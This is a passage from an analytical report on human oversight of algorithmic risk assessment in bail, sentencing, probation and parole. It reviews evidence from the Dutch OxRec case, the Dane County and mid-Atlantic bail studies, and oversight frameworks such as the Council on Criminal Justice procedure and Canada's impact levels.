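The method also had faults. The formula's weights came from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001–2009, and the Dutch service defined 11 of the 13 facts differently from the original developers. The service removed the question about migration background and instead gave everyone 30.75% of the points for it. It treated everyone as free of serious mental illness, including people who had such an illness.

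The inspectorate ran simulations to compare the results with those the formula should have given.

| Risk category shown to the officer | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

"Correct" here means only that the category matched the intended formula, which was a limited predictor for Dutch offenders. The simulation covered possible combinations of answers, so the share among real people may differ. If the share was similar, about 9,000 people a year received the wrong category for general reoffending.

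The faults went unnoticed for about seven years, even though officers had the discretion that many laws require. Before they filled in OxRec, they interviewed people and gathered information on nine areas of life, such as housing, work and attitude. They were told in training material that the tool could not replace their judgment. They could depart from its score if they gave reasons, and their final assessment differed from the score in 22% of cases.

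The small size of the errors explains much of this. When the formula understated the risk of general reoffending, it did so by 4.9 percentage points on average. An officer who reads 34% when the figure should have been 39% cannot tell that it is wrong, because nothing about the person in the room distinguishes a 34% risk from a 39% risk. Officers often never learn whether someone reoffends, so they could not notice a pattern of bad forecasts either.

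OxRec's formula is public, but the service's software showed probation officers only the percentage and the category, not the weight given to each fact. The inspectorate found the faults by examining the program code, its version history and the design documents, which is not part of a probation officer's job.

The service also taught officers to distrust their own judgment. An internal training podcast compared their unaided judgment to tossing a coin, and suggested that an officer whose estimate differed from the score might adjust it if the score was close to the next category. The software asked for a final judgment immediately after displaying the result. Of the five officers the inspectors interviewed, some said that OxRec counted as much as their own estimate and could be the deciding factor in doubtful cases. Others said that they still had to justify their assessment in full and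 were free to depart from the score.

Nothing suggests that the 22% of cases in which officers disagreed were the same as the 21% in which the category was probably wrong. The table on deference above also uses the 78% agreement rate. The inspectorate accepts that it cannot tell whether officers would have decided differently without OxRec.

The probation service paused OxRec on February 12, 2026, and used peer review to check its advice in the meantime. In a letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), the responsible minister regretted the errors but said that nobody could now establish whether they had changed any advice. The minister explained that officers had always based their advice on human judgment, which cannot be reconstructed afterward. The officers' judgment cannot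 be reconstructed only because the service kept no record of what they thought before they saw the score.

The case also bears on the EU's ban on predicting crime. The inspectorate considered that OxRec appears at first sight to meet the definition of a banned system, but placed it outside the ban because an officer's final assessment does not rest on profiling alone. The probation service denied that OxRec was AI at all, a question that *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues) explores at length. If the inspectorate is right, the tool was lawful because of the officers' judgment, even though that judgment did not reveal that the tool was broken.

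People do sometimes resist a faulty score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-abuse hotline whose software displayed some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to disagree. Presumably they could see from a family's records that the score did not fit. The Dutch errors were usually too small to notice this way. A worker who rejects a wrong score protects that family but may not realize that the software needs repair.

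### Advice that comes with an argument

Most of this evidence concerns numbers, labels and short recommendations, but a current language model can write a page explaining why the man accused of stealing a bicycle should post cash bail, then answer the judge's objections. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did, and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

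The persuasion results don't show how far a model would influence a judge. Unlike people approached for a donation, judges hear opposing arguments as part of their job, they have the case file, and a defense lawyer can reply. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's finding of modest effects doesn't settle the question either, because their review excludes software that drafts legal documents.

An AI-written argument could help or harm a judge's independence. It gives the judge claims to check, such as "he missed court twice without an excuse", which the hospital records would disprove. But it also supplies reasons that the judge would otherwise have to work out alone. A judge who sees only a score of 5 out of 6 and is unconvinced by it must look for grounds for setting bail and may find none, whereas a fluent draft already provides them.

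### Which views the evidence supports

The Dutch case counts most against the view that an overseer must catch errors. Officers can correct a score that conflicts with something they know, as the hotline workers apparently did, but they are badly placed to notice a formula that is slightly wrong for thousands of people. A law that relies on officers to find that kind of fault gives the task to people who cannot do it.

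Critics who want agencies to justify a tool before using it can fairly cite OxRec, since a proper software test in 2018 should have caught the swapped formulas. Their broader claim that people cannot resist bad recommendations is less well supported. Much of the experimental evidence for it comes from participants with no expertise or stake in the decision, and judges in several places often reject a tool's advice, although this does not show that they reject the advice that is wrong.

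Albright's study makes it harder to argue that having a person take the final decision is enough. Supporters of that view argue that a named judge will take care because the judge must answer for the result. If a recommendation reduces the blame a judge expects, it weakens that incentive, even though the judge still signs the decision.

Experiments in which people decide before seeing the AI's answer give some support to the requirement that people first have facts of their own. But the Dutch officers had plenty of facts before they opened OxRec, and it is still unclear what they would have concluded without it, because they did not write down a conclusion before seeing the score.

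The evidence supports requiring training and information for meaningful involvement in each case more than it supports requiring attention. Dutch officers spent far longer on each person than a bail judge does, but they had no explanation of how the tool worked or when to doubt it, and their training gave them reasons to doubt themselves rather than the tool.

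## Whether decisions are better with a person, an AI or both

A judge can think independently of a risk score and still make worse decisions than following the score would have produced. Two of the best studies on this subject are about bail, and at first they seem to disagree. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge imposed unnecessary cash bail less often than following the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) alone would have led to. In a large mid-Atlantic US city, most judges did worse than the local algorithm when they overrode it.

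### The outcome nobody sees

The selective labels problem makes it hard to know whether a bail decision was right. If a man accused of stealing a bicycle stays in jail because he can't pay cash bail, nobody can check how he would have behaved if released.

Comparing the later records of people who got different decisions does not solve this. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows why with figures from a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties. In some cases, the judge did not see the PSA, but it would have recommended release without cash bail. Among these cases, 9.8% of people the judge released without cash bail had a new arrest within two years, compared with 14.0% of those for whom the judge required cash bail.

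The judge may have noticed a danger that the formula missed. But cash bail may also have caused some of the later arrests, for instance if people lost their jobs while in jail. It may have prevented others, because a new arrest could not count while someone was locked up. The raw figures fit any mixture of these explanations.

Researchers can get around the problem by using random assignment. They can randomly choose the cases in which a judge sees the score, as they did in Dane County, or study a court where the duty roster assigns defendants to judges more or less at random, as in the mid-Atlantic city.

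### How the Dane County trial compared three ways of deciding

Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The judge saw the PSA in about half of them, chosen at random. Defendants did not know which group they were in, so the PSA could affect their behavior only through the judge's decision. Because clerks calculated the recommendation in every case, the researchers could compare the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and a hypothetical court that always followed the PSA.

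The main results use new arrests as the outcome. The records show false negatives but not false positives, which are needless cash bail orders. The trial can still measure whether the PSA changed the number of false positives.

In a made-up example, a judge decides alone for one group of 1,000 people and with the PSA for another. People are assigned to the groups at random, so about the same number in each, say 750, would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Alone, the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of those 750, so the other 150 face cash bail needlessly. With the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 580 of them, so 170 face cash bail needlessly, which is 20 more false positives. The true number who would stay out of trouble is unknown, but the difference would still be 20 if it were 700 or 800, because it is about the same in both groups and cancels out.

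In symbols, let *FP* be the share of false positives and *TN* the share of people who get a signature bond and stay out of trouble. Random assignment makes *FP* + *TN* equal in the two groups, so

*FP* (with PSA) − *FP* (alone) = *TN* (alone) − *TN* (with PSA).

Both terms on the right are visible in court records. Ben-Michael and colleagues combine the two kinds of error as *FN* + *ℓ* × *FP*, where *FN* and *FP* are the shares of false negatives and false positives, and *ℓ* is how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative. If *ℓ* is 1, the sum is the share of wrong decisions.

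The imaginary court, which always follows the PSA, is harder to assess because no judge in the trial did so. When deciding alone, the judge set cash bail for 89 people to whom the PSA would have given a signature bond. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data, using both halves of the trial to narrow the range.

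### What the trial found

When the judge did not see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommendation, the judge's decision was more lenient than the recommendation in 195 cases and harsher in 89. Agreement was 5.6 percentage points higher when the judge saw the recommendation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 9.7).

Yet the judge set cash bail about as often with the printout (25.6% of cases) as without it (25.2%). The PSA seems to have changed which people had to post cash bail more than it changed how many had to.

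The published article shows the effects on accuracy only in charts, but Shin's *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives the numbers. In the table, a plus sign means more errors. The brackets in the first row show 95% confidence intervals, calculated from Shin's standard errors. The other rows show the best and worst cases and do not account for sampling error.

| Comparison, in percentage points | False positives | False negatives | All errors |
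|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with PSA, compared with judge alone | +2.4 (−1.9 to +6.7) | +1.8 (−1.8 to +5.4) | +4.2 (−2.8 to +11.2) |
| PSA alone, compared with judge alone | +6.7 to +12.7 | −4.0 to +2.0 | +2.7 to +14.7 |
| PSA alone, compared with judge with PSA | +4.2 to +10.2 | −5.8 to +0.2 | −1.6 to +10.4 |

The first row shows no sign that the PSA helped the judge. The estimates lean toward harm, but the intervals include zero, so a small benefit is still possible, though a large one is unlikely. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant evidence that the judge got better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

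An average near zero can hide opposite effects on different groups. In an earlier analysis of the trial, Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the PSA spared some women needlessly harsh decisions while making the judge stricter with men it rated as risky.

The second row supports the finding that the PSA alone did worse than the judge. The PSA would have set cash bail for about 36% of people, and even in the best case this meant 6.7 more needless orders per 100 cases than the judge alone made. How much that matters depends on *ℓ*. The data clearly favor the judge only if a needless bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. A county that considered the two errors equally bad could not be confident from these results that its judge was better. For new violent arrests, Ben-Michael and colleagues put the threshold at 0.35. They tried values of *ℓ*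 from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data clearly favored the PSA alone.

They also looked for the best rule for when to show a judge the recommendation. The best rule was to show it only when the violence flag was set and the other scores were fairly high, but even that would have cut the error rate by only about one percentage point.

The researchers also gave the PSA's facts to Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too produced many more false positives than the judge. This is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. The test would also have made the task harder for a better model, because it left out the police officer's account of the arrest and did not define what made a risk "too high".

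The other results are also tentative because they come from one judge and from interim data, which the published article describes as around 40% of the cases enrolled. Shin adds that the data cover only half the follow-up period and that the team uses them to illustrate methods, "not to draw substantive conclusions". Some people with no new arrest by then may have been arrested later, in which case some apparent false positives were correct decisions.

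### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges always saw an algorithm's recommendation, so the study compares judges who had that recommendation with the algorithm alone. It cannot show how well the judges would have done without it.

A judge may override an algorithm because they accept more risk than the people who set its cut-off, or because they disagree about who is risky. Only the second reason concerns skill at prediction. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that the judge's leniency doesn't affect the result. For example, a judge might release 800 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 130 miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm's choice would be the 800 people with the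 lowest risk scores. If only 110 of those would have done either, the algorithm ranked the defendants better than the judge did.

Part of that 110 can't be observed, because the judge will have detained some of the 800 people the algorithm would release. The researchers can estimate the missing part because judges who cover the same kind of shift get similar defendants, and some of these judges release nearly everyone. The researchers plot each judge's release rate against the share of released people who get into trouble, then extend the line to a release rate of 100%. This estimates the share of all defendants, including those in jail, who would get into trouble if released. Repeating this for people below each score shows how the algorithm would perform at any release rate.

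About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion. On average, their decisions raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be not much above 40%. A more sophisticated algorithm would have beaten 95% of the judges.

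The line also estimated that if the judges had released everyone, 14.7% would have missed court or had a new arrest, which is surprisingly lower than the 15.9% among the people they did release. Taken at face value, this means the judges detained people who were safer than the ones they let go, but the gap is only slightly larger than the standard error, so it may be partly chance. Releasing everyone would still have raised the number of incidents from about 132 to 147 per 1,000 people arrested, because the judges released only 83% of defendants.

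### What marked the better judges

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This does not seem to be luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. They were no more experienced, and their gender, race, party and legal training made no clear difference. Only a background in police work stood out, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

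The better and weaker judges used the facts in the formula in much the same way, so the difference between them seems to come from how they used other information. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts in the formula. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their decisions, but the better judges did better than theirs, which suggests that the other information helped them.

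The weaker judges gave a lot of weight to an out-of-state address or a missing phone number, neither of which predicted much. They gave too little weight to warnings from pretrial staff, such as a note that someone threatened the community. They also set cash bail more often, while the better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

The weaker judges also overreacted to bad news. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

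In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. The better judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants with the same risk more equally than the algorithm did, so their accuracy did not come at the expense of racial fairness.

### How both results can be true

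The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer.

| | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | One judge | 62 judges |
| Tool | PSA with a local grid | The city's own formula |
| Harshest recommendation | Cash bail, for about 36% of people | Detention, for about 16% |
| Cases in which the judge saw it | Half | All |
| Information beyond the formula | The officer's sworn account and what the lawyers said | Mostly a written report, read before the hearing |
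| Outcome | New arrests in the main results | Missed hearings and new arrests together |
| How the study judged the tool | At its own cut-off | At each judge's release rate |

The last row probably explains a good deal. The Dane County grid recommended cash bail for about 11 more people in every 100 than the judge did, and most of the extra orders were unnecessary. This is evidence against the cut-off that local officials chose, but it does not show that the PSA ranks people badly. A grid that recommended cash bail for only the riskiest 25% might have matched the judge or done better. Angelova and colleagues remove the cut-off and compare only the ranking, on which the algorithm did well.

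The judges also had different chances to learn something new. The judge in Dane County held a hearing where a defense lawyer could explain that a client had missed court because he was in the hospital. In the city, judges generally decided before speaking to anyone, and the hearings that followed lasted less than five minutes. People have little to add to a formula if they see roughly the same information and have less time to process it.

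The Dane County judge may also have been unusually good. If one judge in ten can beat an algorithm, a trial with only one judge may happen to include one of them. Given the city's results, it is risky to assume that the next judge in Dane County would do as well.

The Utah trial shows that the effect of the same formula depends heavily on the place. Judges in Utah were much harsher than the PSA. When they did not see it, they released only 18% of people without cash bail, and in 53% of all cases they set cash bail although the PSA would have recommended release. When they saw it, they released about 24% without cash bail. Agreement with the PSA rose by about six points, much as in Dane County, but most of the movement in Utah was toward leniency. Albright's study of Kentucky suggests this may be because official advice changes the consequences judges face for lenient decisions.

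Utah judges made these decisions from paper files, without a hearing. If the bicycle case had come up there, the hospital records would probably not have reached the judge in time for the first decision.

### Combinations outside the courtroom

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better on average than people alone, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Similarly, in a review by Hemmer and colleagues (2021), only 16 of the 53 articles that measured all three reported that the person with the algorithm did best.

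The two comparisons in the 2024 study apply to different situations. A hospital that will always have a doctor read the scans needs to know whether AI makes the doctor better, and on average it does. A welfare office choosing between software and staff needs to know what will give the best result, and adding a person to good software may make the result worse.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI to begin with, and to worsen them when the AI was better. One plausible explanation is that people who know a subject well can tell when to reject the AI's advice, whereas people who are worse than the AI also find it harder to recognize its mistakes. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

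The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so their results may not apply to today's models. Better AI does not necessarily make the combination of a person and AI better, since it leaves fewer errors for people to correct. But current models can explain their reasoning and answer questions, which most of the older systems could not.

Angelova and colleagues summarize studies of working professionals, and the findings are mixed, as the bail results are. Hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse employees. Radiologists did not become more accurate with AI predictions unless they also received background information about the patient. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because doctors know when a guideline does not fit.

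### Aims that arrest records cannot measure

All these comparisons need a correct answer to score decisions against. Bail decisions come closer to having one than most other legal decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law required judges to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new offenses, so it seems fair to evaluate them by how well they predicted those events.

Angelova and colleagues acknowledge in their working paper that sentencing is different, because a judge may pursue several aims at once. Stevenson and Doleac (2022), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when Virginia gave sentencing judges a risk score. Judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were often lenient with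 young defendants, although youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending.

Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, since a 19-year-old is usually less to blame than a 40-year-old who does the same thing. But youth also raises the risk score, so leniency toward young defendants is an error if the only aim is to prevent crime. A study that measures only new arrests will count this leniency as a failure to predict, even if the judge predicted well and decided that something else mattered more.

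Proportionality raises the same difficulty in reverse. Locking up a shoplifter for ten years would stop that person from stealing from shops, so the sentence would look successful in the arrest data. A critic who objects to the sentence has to appeal to something the data don't measure.

Even within bail, predicting trouble is different from knowing what to do about it. Imai, Shin and colleagues divide defendants into four groups, according to whether they would have a new arrest with cash bail and without it:

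- Some would stay out of trouble either way.
- Some would have a new arrest only if the judge released them without cash bail, so cash bail would prevent it.
- Some would have one only if the judge set cash bail, perhaps because jail cost them their home.
- Some would have one whatever the judge did.

A risk score depends only on what people would do without cash bail, so the second and fourth groups both count as "high risk", although cash bail helps only with the second. If the man in the bicycle case missed court because he was in the hospital, cash bail would not have brought him to court. The Dane County results have the same limitation, because a decision to impose cash bail counts as correct if the person would otherwise have been arrested again, even if bail would not have prevented the arrest.

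Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which would assign a value to each decision for each of the four groups. The values could reflect the harm of jailing someone needlessly, which ordinary risk scores leave out. Someone would still have to choose the values, because no amount of court records can determine them, but the proposal makes that choice easier to see and argue about.

These aims do not justify every bad forecast. The weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city did no better when Angelova and colleagues looked separately at new arrests, violent arrests or missed hearings, or at defendants of different ages and races. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant after hearing about someone else's violent crime is not acting out of mercy or a sense of proportion.

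### Where this leaves the six views

A court cannot assume that a human judge will make more accurate decisions than a formula, or that adding a judge will improve the formula's results, so this assumption cannot justify requiring a person to make the final decision. One can still argue that only people should judge people, because that argument does not depend on accuracy. But anyone who makes it should accept that using a human judge may lead to worse outcomes, which in the mid-Atlantic city meant about 300 additional missed hearings and new offenses a year.

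The city's judges had full authority to depart from the recommendation, training in how the scores worked, and a report listing every fact behind them. On paper, this meets most of the conditions for meaningful involvement that the UK's data protection regulator proposes, yet most of these judges still made the outcome worse. The conditions may be necessary for good review, and longer hearings might have helped, but meeting the conditions does not show that a court's review does any good.

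The better judges improved on the algorithm by using information it lacked, but the weaker ones made mistakes by using such information. A missing phone number, for example, is an objective and verifiable fact but a poor reason to keep someone in jail. This supports the stricter reading of the EU exemption, under which the official's facts should be relevant to the forecast.

The results are evidence against any fixed limit on how much a score may count. Most judges in the city would have made fewer mistakes by giving the score more weight, but in Dane County, following the recommendation more often would have led to more needless cash bail. A legislature that set the same limit for both places would make decisions worse in at least one of them. Limits can still be justified on other grounds, such as a defendant's right to challenge a secret formula.

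The view that an overseer must catch and correct errors gains the most support as a standard to test overseers against. Both studies show that researchers can measure whether human discretion helps, even when half of the outcomes are missing. The mid-Atlantic results also confirm that an override rate is a poor guide to a judge's skill. The view loses the most support as an assumption, because the evidence does not support the belief that a typical judge, given the power to correct errors, will correct more than they create.

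Critics who want agencies to justify a tool before using it can point to Dane County, where the grid was harsher than it needed to be and showing it to the judge brought no measurable benefit. They have a weaker case for relying on judges instead, because nobody measured how the city's judges would have done without the algorithm. If the judges ranked defendants badly with its help, they might have done worse alone.

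## How a threshold could be set and tested in criminal justice

An inspector can quickly confirm that a judge signed every bail order. It takes much more work to find out whether the judges considered each case and whether their involvement did any good. An authority that wants AI to support human assessment therefore has to set duties that an outsider can check, and test whether officials who carry them out catch mistakes.

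### A rule for each kind of decision

The duties should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. If software puts case files in the wrong order, a clerk may lose an afternoon, but a wrong parole forecast can keep someone in prison for years. The table shows how an authority could set requirements for five decisions, in rough order of severity. If a requirement is already law somewhere, the jurisdiction is in parentheses. The other entries are proposals.

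| Decision | Facts needed first | Weight the output may carry | Who decides | What to record | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting case files | None | May set the order, but may not score people | A clerk, who can re-sort the files | The sorting rule and any changes to it | Court managers, from a yearly sample |
| Naming a suspect | Verifiable facts linked to a crime (EU, for crime predictions) | A lead, never enough for an arrest | A detective, with a second officer checking any face match | The output and the other evidence | An inspectorate outside the police |
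| Pre-trial detention | Verifiable facts linked to a crime (EU, for crime predictions), plus facts about the risk itself | Never the only reason to detain | The legally responsible official (Virginia) | A provisional order, the output, the final order and the reasons | Researchers outside the court |
| Sentencing | A conviction (everywhere) | May not determine prison or sentence length (Wisconsin, for COMPAS) | The judge (Virginia) | Factors that independently support the sentence (Wisconsin), plus any change made after seeing the output | An appeals court for the sentence (most places), an outside body for the tool |
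| Parole | A conviction (everywhere), plus conduct since the offense | Never the only reason to refuse release | The parole board (Virginia) | Each member's view before and after seeing the output | An inspectorate that can examine the code |

These laws cover who decides, and on what grounds, much better than they cover records and audits. This gap is serious because nobody can tell whether an official followed a rule about facts or weight unless the official kept a record.

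The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring a second officer to check face matches. When Article 14 starts to apply, two competent people will have to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. The rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. However, EU or national lawmakers can exempt police use if they consider the double check disproportionate, so the check could be missing where a mistaken match might lead to an arrest.

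The proposed limits for detention and parole apply only to decisions to lock someone up or keep them locked up. A court needs a justification for locking someone up, so an official should have a reason besides the score, but the official could release someone mainly because of a low score. People who worry more about new crimes will find this lopsided, and evidence alone can't settle the disagreement because it is about values.

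The limits also don't cap the score at a fixed share of the decision, because a cap could make predictions worse in some courts. A judge could give a high score a lot of weight, as long as the record also contains a fact about this defendant that bears on the forecast.

### The Council on Criminal Justice's procedure

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) sets out a voluntary procedure for US police, courts and prisons to follow before adopting an AI tool. Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of Texas, chaired the task force behind it, and Microsoft was among the funders. An agency first defines the problem it wants to solve. If it cannot explain why AI would solve it better than the alternatives, it should pause.

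A team from the agency then checks for six features that rule a tool out unless the agency can remove or fully mitigate them:

- The tool makes decisions about liberty without the possibility of substantial human review.
- It prevents people from contesting a decision.
- It circumvents legal protections such as due process.
- It tracks or deters groups engaged in lawful, protected activity.
- It selects people by race or another protected characteristic, with unjustified discriminatory effects.
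- It systematically undermines human dignity, for example by publicly shaming people.

The first item is weaker than it looks because it tests only whether review is possible. A court would pass even if its judges approved every printout without reading it, as long as they could have opened the files.

Next, the team rates the tool's risk and its opportunity, meaning its potential benefit. The risk is substantial if the tool influences decisions such as arrest, bail, sentencing or parole. The opportunity depends on whether the tool improves on current practice, how good the evidence is, whether the people affected support it, and whether it is worth the cost. The two ratings lead to one of four recommendations.

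| | Substantial opportunity | Low opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial risk | Implement carefully, with every safeguard | Generally avoid |
| Low risk | Deploy with the basic safeguards | Weigh costs and benefits first |

Under these criteria, the Dane County bail grid would probably belong in "generally avoid". It influences pretrial release, so the risk is substantial, and the interim trial data showed no measurable benefit from giving it to the judge. A county in Utah could classify the same formula differently if it valued the more lenient decisions that followed its use there. It seems right to allow different answers, because the Council on Criminal Justice wants agencies to compare a tool with their current practice, which varies widely between courts.

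The four most serious decisions in the table of duties all count as substantial risk, so the two-level scale does not distinguish a police lead from a prison sentence. The task force chose two levels to push agencies toward stronger safeguards even for tools that seem only moderately risky.

For every tool, staff must receive training in its limits and in automation bias, see the information behind each recommendation, and write down a reason for every override. For substantial-risk tools, the agency adds validation by independent experts, a community committee, and ways for people to challenge decisions and submit new information. The fuller text, the Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), sets a minimum of six months for the pilot and requires a full reassessment every year.

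The Council on Criminal Justice defines meaningful human oversight as review with access to information, enough time, training, authority to override, documentation and accountability. This definition resembles the UK Information Commissioner's criteria but adds time, without indicating how much is enough. Agencies must also decide whether people review the AI's output before or after anyone acts on it, and for a bail order the review should come before.

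The procedure has two weaknesses as a test of human judgment. Staff must explain why they departed from a recommendation but not why they followed one. Agencies must also track the tool's error rates and evaluate their training, but they do not have to find out whether reviewers notice wrong outputs.

### Three case studies

In September 2026 the task force applied its procedure to three hypothetical uses in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026): police software that drafts incident reports from body-camera audio, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI, and prison software that classifies inmates. The task force does not rate any product. It holds that the same technology can raise different questions depending on who uses it, for what purpose, on whom, and with how much capacity for oversight.

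AI-drafted police reports are the most favorable example for human review, because the officer who checks the draft was usually at the scene and can compare it with what they saw. Mistakes still get through. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, told local police not to draft reports with AI after one otherwise excellent report mentioned an officer who had not been there, according to Route Fifty's *Slow approach to law enforcement AI could combat errors and bias* (2025). The US Justice Department's COPS Office describes another department that set a limit by severity. It consulted prosecutors in Oklahoma and, for the time being, used the software only for minor incidents without an arrest.

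An inspector can easily check that limit by looking for arrests among the AI-drafted reports, but the limit is cruder than the task force's approach. An incident that seems minor at the time may become evidence in a serious case a year later, when nobody remembers the scene well enough to correct the draft.

In public defense, the person relying on AI is the defendant's own lawyer. If the software leaves a hospital record out of its summary of a client's file, the judge may never hear about that record. For general-purpose tools, the task force advises recording at least that staff used AI, what they used it for, what kind of review followed and who did it. It also warns that someone who pastes AI text into a court filing without substantive review has in effect delegated a professional judgment to a machine.

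Prison classification shows why audits should be scheduled in advance. Classification affects how inmates live and what services they can use, and officials may repeat it many times during a sentence. The University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *New Mexico Corrections Department (NMCD) External Classification Validation Study* reports that nobody had validated the state's classification tools since their introduction in 2003. A yearly reassessment would have revealed this much earlier.

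### Canada's four levels of impact

Canada's federal government uses a finer scale. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* uses a department's answers to a questionnaire to score its project and place it at one of four impact levels, each with its own duties. The 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* places decisions with brief, reversible effects at the lowest level and those with irreversible effects at the highest.

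A system may decide without a person's direct involvement at the two lower levels, but at the two upper levels people must take part at specific points and a person must make the final decision. Experts must also review any project at level 2 or above, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The government was revising the directive and planned to publish the result in late spring 2025, according to GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, so some details may have changed.

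The directive binds federal departments and would not govern a bail court, but two of its features would suit one. First, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. Unlike an organization in the UK, a department therefore gains nothing by overstating what its reviewers do.

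Second, carrying out the duties for a level does not move the project to a lower one. Training a judge makes a detention tool safer, but a wrong detention still harms the defendant just as much. The department can change the level only by completing a new assessment with updated information.

The weak point is that the department assesses its own project and has a reason to prefer a low score. Peer review only partly solves this, because a project wrongly scored at level 1 is exempt from it.

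### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways regulators could check compliance with oversight rules. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an empirical test, the overseer works with the system for a set time while researchers count how many bad outputs the overseer notices and correctly overrides.

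A checklist takes little effort, but oversight that does not work can still pass it. A test measures whether the oversight works, but it requires people who can run psychological studies. The results may not carry over from one setting to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result.

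That order suits minor uses such as sorting files. It is too weak for detention, because a reviewer can clearly pass the checklist and still add more errors than they correct. A court that detains people should test its reviewers whatever the checklist result.

Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if an agency justifies it afterward. An authority can avoid this by choosing the test and the passing level before it sees any results.

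Five tests are available, and each measures something different.

### Records made during ordinary work

If an official records a provisional judgment before seeing the output, an auditor can check whether the output changed the official's mind. Suppose a judge writes 100 provisional bail orders before opening the printouts, and 70 match the recommendations. The judge then changes 18 of the other 30 to match and leaves the rest alone. Final agreement is 88%, but the more useful figure is 18 of 30, the share of disagreements in which the judge switched. An auditor can read those 18 files to see whether the printout drew attention to a fact the judge had missed, such as a pending charge, or whether the judge simply deferred to the recommendation.

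The comparison cannot show whether the 18 changes were improvements. A judge could also undermine it by looking at the score first, writing something vague or guessing what the tool will recommend. Software can make this harder by offering fixed choices and hiding the printout until the judge saves one, but it can't stop a judge from working out the score from a public points table.

Written reasons are useful when an auditor can check their claims against the hearing record. In *When AI informs the decision*, Fleming and Broaddus propose that prisons record the tool's recommendation, the staff's decision and the reasons for any difference, and they offer a four-month plan for introducing these records. Like the task force's rule, their proposal doesn't require staff to explain why they agreed with a recommendation. Officials should give reasons whether they agree or disagree, as Hayes's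 original bill in Virginia would have required.

Officials can easily fake reasons by copying a stock phrase into every file, and they can now have a language model write a different, plausible reason for each one. An auditor could search for repeated wording, then ask a sample of officials to discuss their cases without notes. Even a sincere reason may not be what persuaded the official.

Reading the reasons for overrides is a better way to judge human review than counting the overrides. US federal officers who supervise people after a conviction can depart from the risk level that a formula assigns. *Risk Assessment Overrides*, a study of those departures, found that they did not improve prediction. An agency that publishes its override rate, as the task force recommends, should therefore not present a high rate as proof of good review.

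Time per case is the easiest measure to collect because most software already records it, but it can only be used to identify reviews that were too short to be genuine. Logging whether the judge opened the hospital records before signing the order would be more informative, although officials who learned about the log could click through every document without reading it.

### Hiding the output at random

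A court can learn how much a tool affects its decisions by hiding the output in randomly chosen cases and comparing the results, as the Dane County trial did. The comparison reveals influence that officials' recorded reasons would not, including influence the officials do not notice.

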